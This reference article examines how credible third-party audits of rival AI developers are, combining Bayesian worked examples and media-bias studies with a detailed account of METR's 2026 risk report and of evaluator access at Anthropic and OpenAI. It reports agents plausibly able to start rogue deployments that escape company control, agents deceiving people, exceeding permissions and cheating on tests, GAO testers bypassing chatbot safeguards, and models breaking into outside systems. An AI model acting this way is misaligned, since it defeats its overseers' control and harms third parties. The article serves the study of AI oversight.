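# Credibility of third-party audits that report failures across rival AI developers

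## Why a report against all sides might be believed

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, a body that is neither the developer nor its customer examines the developer's systems or practices. These audits include tests of a model before its release, reviews of a company's safety procedures, and investigations after something goes wrong. Most concern the "frontier" developers, a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose general-purpose systems are at or near the limit of what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far models can carry out long tasks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities for the British government. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices.

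Some of these bodies now report on several competitors at once, as METR did in its 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Each is a monitor, an outside body that examines several parties and reports on their conduct. Human rights groups have long worked on the theory that a monitor protects itself against accusations of bias by criticizing every side. Under Amnesty International's early rule of balance, for example, its groups took up prisoners from opposing political blocs. A sound argument supports this theory, but the argument holds only under certain conditions, and many experiments provide evidence against the theory.

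### Why readers suspect auditors of bias

Auditors matter more to AI policy than they did a few years ago, largely because governments have left so much to them. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that no law yet requires a developer to submit to one, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Auditors therefore negotiate their terms with the companies they examine.

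The most important of those terms is access, meaning the models, documents, systems and staff that an examined party lets the monitor see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the work. A contract might give the examined party a publication veto, which is the right to stop a report from appearing, or a redaction right, which is the right to remove specified information. Several of the paper's contributors work for auditing bodies and so have a professional interest in the subject, but auditors' own disclosures support their account. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before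 its release and received four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

Financial and personal ties between evaluators and developers give readers further reason for doubt. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. Evaluators and developers also often know one another personally.

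Readers may also suspect an auditor of being too harsh. A group that campaigns for limits on AI has an apparent motive to find fault with every developer. And because developers compete for the same customers and staff, a poor result for one helps the rest, so a reader who sees one company singled out may wonder whether the auditor favors a rival. An auditor can therefore seem too soft on the whole industry, too hard on it, or partial to one firm, and evidence against one of these suspicions may not address the others.

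### Belief, action and balance

A report's credibility is how far it changes readers' beliefs about the party examined, while its influence is how far it changes what developers, governments or the public do. Suppose an auditor shows that a company's safeguards against misuse are easy to defeat. Legislators may fully believe the report but pass no law, in which case it has credibility without influence. Or the company may publicly dispute the finding while fixing the safeguards that week because the story embarrasses it. Naming and shaming, which means publicly identifying a party as a violator to change its conduct, can work this way even when few readers have changed their minds.

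The word "balance" is similarly confusing because it can refer to even-handed reporting or to equal blame. Even-handed reporting means applying the same standard and scrutiny to every party, whatever the findings. An auditor that gives two developers' models the same ten tests over the same number of days, and then reports nine failures for the first and one for the second, has been even-handed. Equal blame means reporting similar amounts of fault for every party, which is sometimes accurate. If both developers had failed nine tests, an even-handed auditor would have blamed them equally. False balance is equal blame where the parties' conduct was unequal. The auditor in the example would commit it by padding the better developer's chapter with trivial complaints until the two chapters looked equally damning.

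The distinction matters because readers see the findings directly but little of the procedure. They can see on the first page that a report blames all sides equally, but most have to infer whether the auditor applied one standard throughout, and the amount of blame on each side is one of the few clues they have.

### Findings against a source's own leaning

Much of the theory about such inferences comes from work on political advice. In a 1985 model in *The Journal of Politics*, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational person relying on imperfect advice does better to consult an adviser who shares their leaning than a neutral one, even if biased advice is no cheaper and no more pleasant to hear. This is because advice is useful only when it can change a decision. An adviser who nearly always favors a plan will oppose it only if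 the evidence against it is strong, so their rare objection is enough to stop a leader who was about to go ahead. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the point to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of a plan's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

As an invented example, suppose a reader puts the chance that a developer is unsafe at 30%. A friendly auditor passes every safe developer and fails an unsafe one only half the time. Since it never fails a safe developer, any developer it fails must be unsafe. A reader who follows its verdicts will be right 85% of the time, against 70% for a reader who assumes that the developer is safe. An unfriendly auditor fails every unsafe developer and half of the safe ones. Its fail raises the chance that the developer is unsafe only to 46% (0.30 divided by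 0.65). The developer is still more likely to be safe, so the fail doesn't change the reader's decision and accuracy stays at 70%.

This result depends on the kind of bias. In the example, both auditors issue some false verdicts, which economists call bias by commission. A source with bias by omission never reports anything false but sometimes withholds information. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, show that the advice then reverses, so someone who believes that a developer is safe should consult the source most likely to report danger, because silence will leave the original belief in place. Bias by omission may be more relevant to AI, because a publication veto or a redaction right more readily produces gaps in a report than false statements.

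People may not discount biased sources as rational models predict. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel paid laboratory subjects to guess whether a hidden state was "green" or "orange," and let them choose between two computerized sources whose biases they could see. Subjects who chose the better source improved on their initial guess about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one. Yet subjects who always picked the source biased toward their existing belief were as common as those who chose correctly, and many defended the habit with careful but mistaken arguments about probability. The subjects had no political attachment to either color, so the error seems to lie in their reasoning, as Charness and colleagues conclude. Rational models therefore need to be tested against how readers actually treat biased sources.

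Newspaper endorsements provide one such test. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, asked whether American voters pay more attention to an endorsement when it goes against the newspaper's usual politics. In their model, a newspaper receives a noisy but unbiased signal about which presidential candidate is better, and it endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds a threshold *p*. A right-leaning newspaper has a high threshold and a left-leaning one has a low threshold. Readers know the threshold but never see the signal. On seeing a Democratic endorsement, a rational reader raises his or her estimate of the Democrat's quality in proportion to

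φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *p* and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The denominator is the probability that this newspaper endorses the Democrat, and the ratio rises with *p*. For a Republican endorsement the denominator is Φ(*p*) instead. If a newspaper endorses Democrats 90% of the time, the formula makes its rare Republican endorsement nine times as informative as its usual Democratic one.

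Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008), the working paper that preceded the article, used data from the National Annenberg Election Surveys of 2000 and 2004. The surveys polled hundreds of people a day in the months before each election and asked which newspaper they read most often, so the study could compare a newspaper's readers before and after its endorsement appeared. The sample contained 32,014 people, 12% of whom answered after the endorsement, and covered 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004. The study estimated each newspaper's leaning from its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. By this measure, the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and the *Dallas Morning News* had a 17% chance.

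Both newspapers endorsed as predicted, and each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made surprising endorsements that year, and each persuaded about 3% of its readers to switch. Across the whole sample, whether a newspaper had endorsed a candidate had no statistically detectable effect on readers' intentions. Endorsements weighted by their credibility did have a detectable effect, even when Knight and Chiang included both measures together.

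The effect grew stronger when the analysis covered only readers who called themselves moderates, which counts against the explanation that strongly partisan newspapers simply have few undecided readers left to persuade. However, the result weakened when the model allowed a separate trend over the campaign for each newspaper's readership, and it lost statistical significance when the analysis used the preferences of all local residents in place of those of actual readers. The published article reports the same general finding, but the effects are modest, and they arose among readers with years of experience of a newspaper's politics, whereas few people know an AI auditor that well.

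### A worked example with two developers

A finding against every side resembles a surprising endorsement, because an auditor that secretly favored one developer would probably not fail it. If the auditor does fail its suspected favorite, the auditor's verdict on the rival should be easier to believe. The following example, created for this reference with invented numbers, shows how much easier.

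Developers A and B are each unsafe with probability 0.3, independently. An honest auditor fails an unsafe developer 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. It therefore fails each developer with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 and passes it with probability 0.69. If a reader knows the auditor is honest, a fail for A raises the reader's probability that A is unsafe from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77. A fail can't raise it above 0.77, because even an honest auditor's tests are sometimes wrong.

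Now suppose that the reader thinks the auditor equally likely to be honest or to be B's ally, which always fails A and always passes B. The auditor reports that A fails and B passes. The steps are these:

1. An honest auditor produces this report with probability 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214. Multiplied by the prior probability of honesty, 0.5, this gives 0.107.
2. B's ally produces the report every time. Multiplied by 0.5, this gives 0.5.
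3. The probability that the auditor is honest, given the report, is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.5) = 0.18.
4. If the auditor is honest, A is unsafe with probability 0.77. If the auditor is B's ally, the report carries no information and the probability stays at 0.3. The reader's new belief is 0.18 × 0.77 + 0.82 × 0.3 = 0.38.

The report barely changes the reader's belief that A is unsafe. If the auditor had failed both developers, that belief would have risen to 0.77, because B's ally never fails B and so the auditor would have to be honest. In its simplest form, the argument for criticizing every side is that the fail for B makes the fail for A believable.

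However, the argument assumes that readers suspect the auditor only of partisanship. Suppose instead that the auditor is honest with probability 1/2, B's ally with probability 1/4, and hostile to everyone with probability 1/4, and that a hostile auditor always fails both developers. The table repeats the steps above for both sets of suspicions. Its middle columns give the probability of each kind of auditor multiplied by the probability that it would issue the report.

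| What readers suspect | Report | Honest | B's ally | Hostile to all | Auditor is honest, given the report | A is unsafe, given the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship only | A fails, B passes | 0.107 | 0.500 | – | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Partisanship only | Both fail | 0.048 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Partisanship or general hostility | A fails, B passes | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
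| Partisanship or general hostility | Both fail | 0.048 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

If the auditor might be hostile to all developers, a report that fails both is less persuasive than a report that fails only one (0.38 against 0.44). The fail for B still rules out the ally, but a hostile auditor always fails both, whereas an honest one does so only about one time in ten. A campaigning organization that gives every company a bad grade has this problem, at least with readers who already think it dislikes the industry.

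Such an auditor can recover its credibility if its findings vary with the parties' conduct. Suppose it had passed B's previous model a year earlier, and that model's safety has no bearing on the new one's. The hostile auditor never passes anyone, so the earlier pass rules it out. If the auditor now fails both developers, that rules out the ally too, and belief that A is unsafe returns to 0.77, which further fails alone could not have achieved.

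False balance destroys information in a different way. An auditor might test honestly but, to appear balanced, report that both developers failed whenever either did. The probability of that report is 1 − 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.52, rising to 1 − 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.86 if A is unsafe. A reader who knows the rule should therefore put the chance that A is unsafe at 0.3 × 0.86 / 0.52 = 0.49, compared with 0.77 after an honest report that both failed. The chance is lower even if the reader trusts the auditor's motives, because the rule produces the same report whether A failed or only B did.

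The problem is harder when every developer really is behaving badly, because an honest auditor will then fail them all and its report will look just like a hostile one. The findings may still vary by area, for example if a developer fails on security but passes on its handling of misuse. If they do not, readers need another way to check the auditor's honesty. One option is a back-check, in which someone else makes a second, independent measurement to test whether the auditor reported truthfully, but this requires access to the same systems.

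### When both camps see bias

The worked example gives every reader the same suspicions, but in an actual dispute, supporters of each side bring their own. The best-known evidence on how they respond is discouraging for monitors. In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the Beirut refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut. American television covered the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it at length. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed 36 minutes of this coverage, from six network news broadcasts, to 144 Stanford University students. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed in their views.

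The students then rated the programs on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair and impartial. Pro-Israeli students averaged 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group found the same tape slanted toward the other side. Neutral students averaged 3.8.

The two groups also disagreed about what the broadcasts contained. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel had been favorable and 26% unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the coverage to turn undecided viewers against its own side. Faulty perception explained only part of the dispute over fairness, because the groups still differed sharply after Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for what the students thought they had seen. Someone convinced that one party bears most of the guilt will see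 an account that divides the guilt as distorted, even if they describe the account correctly.

This second mechanism is a problem for a monitor that relies on blaming all sides equally to be believed. In the worked example, failing B reassures A's supporters that the auditor is not B's ally. But if they think B is much worse than A, they may take a report that fails both as proof that the auditor went easy on B. B's supporters can likewise complain that it went easy on A.

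Expertise does not seem to reduce the perception of bias. Within both camps, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict more highly saw more bias against their side (correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students). Knowledge was closely correlated with emotional involvement, so the study could not fully separate the two. Still, it suggests that the people best equipped to check an audit of an AI company, many of whom work for that company or a rival, may be among the most likely to call it unfair.

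Researchers have since found hostile media effects in scores of experiments and surveys, across many subjects and countries. The effect has limits, some of which the original team found. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters just before the 1980 presidential election, 66% thought that the media had been fair and impartial. Of the minority who saw favoritism, 89% believed that it had hurt their own candidate. In follow-up studies after the election, supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated particular articles and showed no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few of them still cared. The effect occurs among people with strong attachments in a live dispute. Legislators, corporate customers and ordinary readers who have no favorite among AI developers may well respond to a report against all sides much as the worked example predicts.

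Students in the Beirut study rated the fairness of the coverage, but the study did not test whether watching it changed their views about who was responsible for the massacre. People can resent a source and still learn from it. The study does undermine a defense that monitors are often tempted to use, that complaints from both sides prove a report was fair. Vallone, Ross and Lepper had no independent measure of how fair the broadcasts were, and opposing camps could have objected just as strongly whether the broadcasts were scrupulous or careless. If Anthropic's admirers and OpenAI's both protest against an audit, their protests are weak evidence about its quality, and judging it requires looking at how the auditor did the work.

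## METR's 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

On May 19, 2026, METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first assessment of several rival developers at once. The report examines the risk that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could escape those companies' control. A long footnote to the summary explains what the companies could remove, what METR chose to leave out, and why, so readers can judge much of the procedure as well as the findings.

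### How METR made the report

METR had settled on the basic design by late 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November 2025, describes a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR wanted to find out whether frontier developers "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. Earlier evaluations had mostly examined one model around the time of its public release. But a developer may use a model internally before releasing it, and the danger from that use depends on the company's safeguards as well as on the model.

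METR assessed the companies as they stood between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The work had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.
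3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It presented the draft as a notice, not a request for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to comments.

No company had the right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. METR wrote in a thread on X, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies "had no editorial control." That is literally accurate, since they could not veto publication, but they could redact their own facts, which could also force METR to cut statements that depended on those facts. Later in 2026, Anthropic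 did hold a publication veto over a separate METR review, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company redacted nothing.

According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR supplemented the companies' accounts by studying the agents' abilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. It also tested public models and drew on system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Other researchers can check the public models and system cards, but they have to trust METR about the rest.

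METR also had deeper evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies. A METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its oversight of agents, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately. METR had done nothing comparable at Google, Meta or OpenAI. In this respect the assessment was not fully even-handed, and Anthropic was the most exposed because it had given METR the most access.

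### What METR concluded

METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment," which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

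METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Part of the evidence comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. METR collected the incidents from system cards and other public documents, from private reports by the companies, and from its own tests, where it found agents cheating.

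The total doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the tasks they completed honestly. It will also rise whenever developers disclose more, even if agents behave no worse. A more informative figure from the report, cited in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, is that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. That figure describes behavior on very difficult tests rather than in ordinary use.

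METR is more credible because it reported both bad and good news. If it were protecting the companies that give it access, it probably wouldn't have reported that their agents could plausibly go rogue. An auditor hostile to the whole industry, like the one in the earlier worked example, would have had little reason to add that the companies could still shut a rogue deployment down. The report is weaker evidence about whether METR favors one company over another, because METR reached a single conclusion about all four.

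### METR's view of its own role

METR has been reluctant to call itself an auditor. METR's *Featured Research* dates its first published evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to March 2023, when its staff still worked within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Some readers took that work for an audit, and METR later publicly clarified that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered them, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to inform deployment decisions. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task), and it never saw the final version that OpenAI released. METR added that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, whoever ended up doing the audits.

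By 2026 METR could publish an industry report without permission and had access to the companies' best internal models. These are large changes, and the report qualifies as a third-party audit in the broad sense. But METR's summary describes no promise by any company to act on the findings, and METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability."

METR has sometimes described its work more ambitiously in public. Its president, Chris Painter, has described it as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being," according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In its progress report to supporters, METR called the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. It did not repeat the limits in the footnote, so someone who read only the progress report would have little reason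 to suspect how much control the companies had kept.

### What the stated limits hide

No company had a veto over the report, but any company could keep itself out of it by silently leaving the pilot before approving the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read what METR had found about it and then withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

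Suppose eight companies join such an exercise, four of them have a serious problem, and two of those four leave after reading their private reports. The published report would then cover six companies, two of which have the problem. Readers would think the problem affects a third of companies, when it affects half of the original eight.

There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot. METR lists Amazon and the four participants as companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but it gives no date or details, so the listing is not evidence that Amazon joined this exercise and withdrew. When companies can withdraw without disclosure, outsiders can only guess whether a developer missing from the report took part. METR could have removed most of the doubt, without naming anyone, by stating how many companies had started.

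A hidden departure would weaken METR's reassuring finding more than its worrying one. The finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments would still stand, because it rests on evidence from the companies that stayed. The finding that agents could not make such deployments robust would be less certain to hold across the industry, because the company that left might have the most capable agents or the weakest controls. Even if no company leaves, the option to leave can influence a report by giving the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

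The companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, but METR saw what they removed and could take it into account. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It concedes that deciding what was important was a subjective judgment and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It also reports that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. The full version would therefore presumably have been more persuasive, and probably less comfortable for the companies.

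Readers can therefore give the report's contents ordinary weight but should infer little from its omissions. If it describes no incident of a certain kind, there may have been none, or a company may have removed it. Even basic facts are missing. In the video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), presenter Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, pointed out that METR did not reveal whether it had tested Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most powerful models at the time. METR had a better arrangement for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

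METR also left out some unflattering claims because, it said, they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. A careful author might drop such claims for that reason alone, but METR mentions the omissions while discussing how its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It does not say whether it dropped weak claims that flattered the companies as readily. If it did not, the report leans slightly in the industry's favor, though not necessarily toward any one company.

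METR can't study an internal model without the developer's consent, so one reader, commenting under METR's summary, reasonably concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That need has not stopped METR from criticizing a developer. On May 8, eleven days before the industry report appeared, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The relationship evidently survived, because Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October. Google or Meta might have reacted differently.

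### Whether to compare the companies

METR also tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety." The best reason for this is that participation was voluntary. If METR had announced that it would rank the companies, the one that expected to come last could have left without anyone knowing, and the next-worst would then have faced the same choice. Comparisons would be easier to publish if departures were public, because customers and legislators could ask why a company had left, and staying might be less embarrassing.

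A joint verdict also keeps attention on a problem that the companies share. Wiblin understood METR to have found that agents could start minimal rogue deployments at all four. He warned his audience not to conclude that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable, because it was only the first to invite an outsider to test its systems. A ranking based on this uneven evidence could have penalized Anthropic for its openness. A tally of the catalogued incidents by company would likewise partly measure openness, because a developer that publishes a thorough system card gives METR more incidents to collect than one that publishes little.

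The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress and has less need of the companies' goodwill, has also declined to compare AI developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests in which GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. GAO named the four products but did not identify them individually in the detailed findings. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons. Comparison would have been difficult anyway, because investigators tried one scenario on two of the platforms and a different scenario on the other two.

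But GAO's reason was statistical, whereas METR listed its restraint among the effects of its relationships with the companies. METR may also have had sound statistical reasons, but it does not give them in its summary. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the evidence showed no important differences, was too limited to reveal any, or revealed differences that METR chose not to emphasize.

One argument against giving four companies a single public assessment is that it weakens their incentive to improve safety. None of them loses customers or staff to a safer rival, and a company that has invested heavily in safeguards gets no credit for it. Legislators deciding whom to investigate and businesses deciding whose agents to use learn that the industry has a problem, but not where it is worst.

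When an auditor withholds comparisons between developers, journalists and commentators may supply rougher ones. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) illustrated METR's findings with one incident involving an OpenAI model and another involving an Anthropic agent, but none from Google or Meta. A casual reader might infer that OpenAI and Anthropic have the worst-behaved models, though two incidents cannot establish that. Wiblin, while presenting the report, compared several developers on a security control he thought relevant.

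Rankings can also prompt individual companies to respond. Later in 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safe practices in frontier development, graded five developers on their public evidence of planning for a model that tries to evade human control. OpenAI did best, and Anthropic and Meta did worst. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI representative replied that the company had a procedure for restricting or shutting down a model and had already used it. Google objected that the grades did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. None of these replies shows that a company became safer, and grades based on public documents reward disclosure at least as much as good practice. Still, the public learned something about individual companies that a joint verdict would not have revealed.

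METR's choice to assess the companies jointly seems defensible for a first voluntary exercise, since a ranking of two companies might have been less useful than a joint assessment of four. This argument would be much weaker if the law required developers to take part, because they could no longer leave to avoid embarrassment. An auditor can also judge each company against a fixed standard and publish the results separately, without a joint verdict or a ranking, much as METR judged Anthropic's risk argument on May 8 without comparing it with other developers'.

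### How people used the report

Press coverage of the report seems to have been thin. In its progress report for March to June, METR highlighted one piece of media coverage, a *New York Times* profile from April 17, a month before the industry report came out. Futurism's article was one of the few news stories about the report in May. Its headline was alarming, but the article named all four companies and included METR's view that agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment.

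Much of the closer attention came from people already concerned about AI risk, including 80,000 Hours and the Secure AI Now newsletter. They generally accepted METR's findings and sometimes simplified them. METR had written that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but the published introduction to Wiblin's video omitted "plausibly." Wiblin had recorded the video on May 15, before the report was public. He praised all four companies for taking part, which suggests that participation earned them some goodwill despite the unfavorable finding. No one appears to have measured whether the report changed the minds of less worried readers.

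The four companies do not seem to have published responses to METR's findings, whereas Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all submitted written responses to GAO, which had tested their products without their cooperation. METR's four companies may have had less to rebut, since each had commented on the draft or had the chance to, and the published conclusion singled none of them out.

Later news coverage used the report as background. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR then called for independent investigations of such episodes. The Decoder's article on that call cited the 44 documented incidents as evidence of a wider pattern. In September, Business Standard's profile of METR mentioned the four-company assessment in one sentence, among METR's other projects.

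On September 30, METR's Chris Painter testified to the U.S. Senate about industry-wide patterns as well as the break-in (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). He urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Several lawmakers supported more public reporting of incidents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026), but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

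The May report probably had little to do with this. The July break-in had given senators a specific company and victim to discuss, and Krishnan's account of the hearing does not mention the report. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, preferred product liability, under which a company pays for harm that its product caused. A joint finding about four companies may support a general case for regulation, but it would be of little use in deciding which of them should pay.

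### Evidence of changed conduct

The clearest example of a company changing its conduct came before the report appeared. According to 80,000 Hours, METR researcher David Rein found a fault during the project inside Anthropic, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. METR published an account of that project on March 26, almost eight weeks before the industry report, so the fix can't have been a response to public criticism in May. It shows that an outsider with good access can get a fault repaired privately, but not whether naming four companies together puts pressure on any of them.

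There is no public evidence that Google, Meta or OpenAI changed a safeguard because of the report. Each received private findings and may have acted on them quietly, as companies often prefer to do with security problems. Under the terms of the pilot, there is no public record of what METR found at each company, so outsiders cannot check whether the company fixed it.

Anthropic changed its terms for METR in October, giving six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors and allowing them to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* links the announcement to concerns that developers had too much influence over independent reviews. METR's footnote had described that influence in detail, but the summer's break-ins had also increased the pressure on developers, and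 the public record does not show how much each contributed to the change.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which could provide better evidence. Because the exercise examines companies instead of individual models, METR could ask each participant what it had done about the first findings. The public would learn the answers only if METR got permission to publish them company by company.

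## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR based its four-company report on information the developers chose to supply. Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it much more access, including to internal code, unpublished data and the staff who worked with them. Closer access should make an evaluator's findings about one company more reliable, but it can also make comparisons between companies less fair, because evaluators can only find faults in what they are able to examine.

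### Why the most open company may look worst

Suppose developers A and B each have 50 serious faults, spread evenly through their systems. A lets an auditor inspect 60% of its systems, while B allows only 10%. The auditor runs the same tests at both and finds every fault in the parts it inspects. On average, it will report 30 faults at A and 5 at B. Even if B had twice as many faults as A, the auditor would report only about 10 of them, a third of the number reported at A. Unequal access therefore makes the more open company look much worse, even though the auditor applied the same standard to both.

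If an auditor publishes the share of each company it inspected, readers can correct for this by dividing each count by that share, which gives an estimate of 50 faults for both companies. But B's count would fall between 3 and 7 about three times in four, so its estimated total could easily be 30 or 70. The correction also fails if B chooses which tenth to show. If B shows its best-run department, where faults are half as common as in the company overall, the auditor will find two or three and estimate a total of about 25.

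Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of these cases on July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there, from January. The number of known incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic was preparing to share records with an outsider, not because its models had behaved worse.

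A wider search doesn't always add to the list of reported incidents. Anthropic then expanded its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and reported no other case of similar or worse severity. A rival that has searched less can make only the much weaker claim that it knows of no further incidents.

METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, going back to 2023, and produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, produced without any company's involvement, concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access and free use of its models. Someone who counted the problems in these reports would learn a lot about OpenAI and Anthropic but almost nothing about how they compare with the rest of the industry.

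### Who controls the published text

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to publish what it finds. Publication terms varied a good deal during 2026, even between exercises at the same company.

OpenAI's pilot ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, each sent one researcher. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

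CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on October 15. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report, is in the lowest. The table compares these terms with those of the OpenAI pilot and of two METR exercises at Anthropic that began before the announcement.

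| Exercise or tier | What evaluators could see | The company's power over the text | What evaluators could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad public summary only, with redaction of sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
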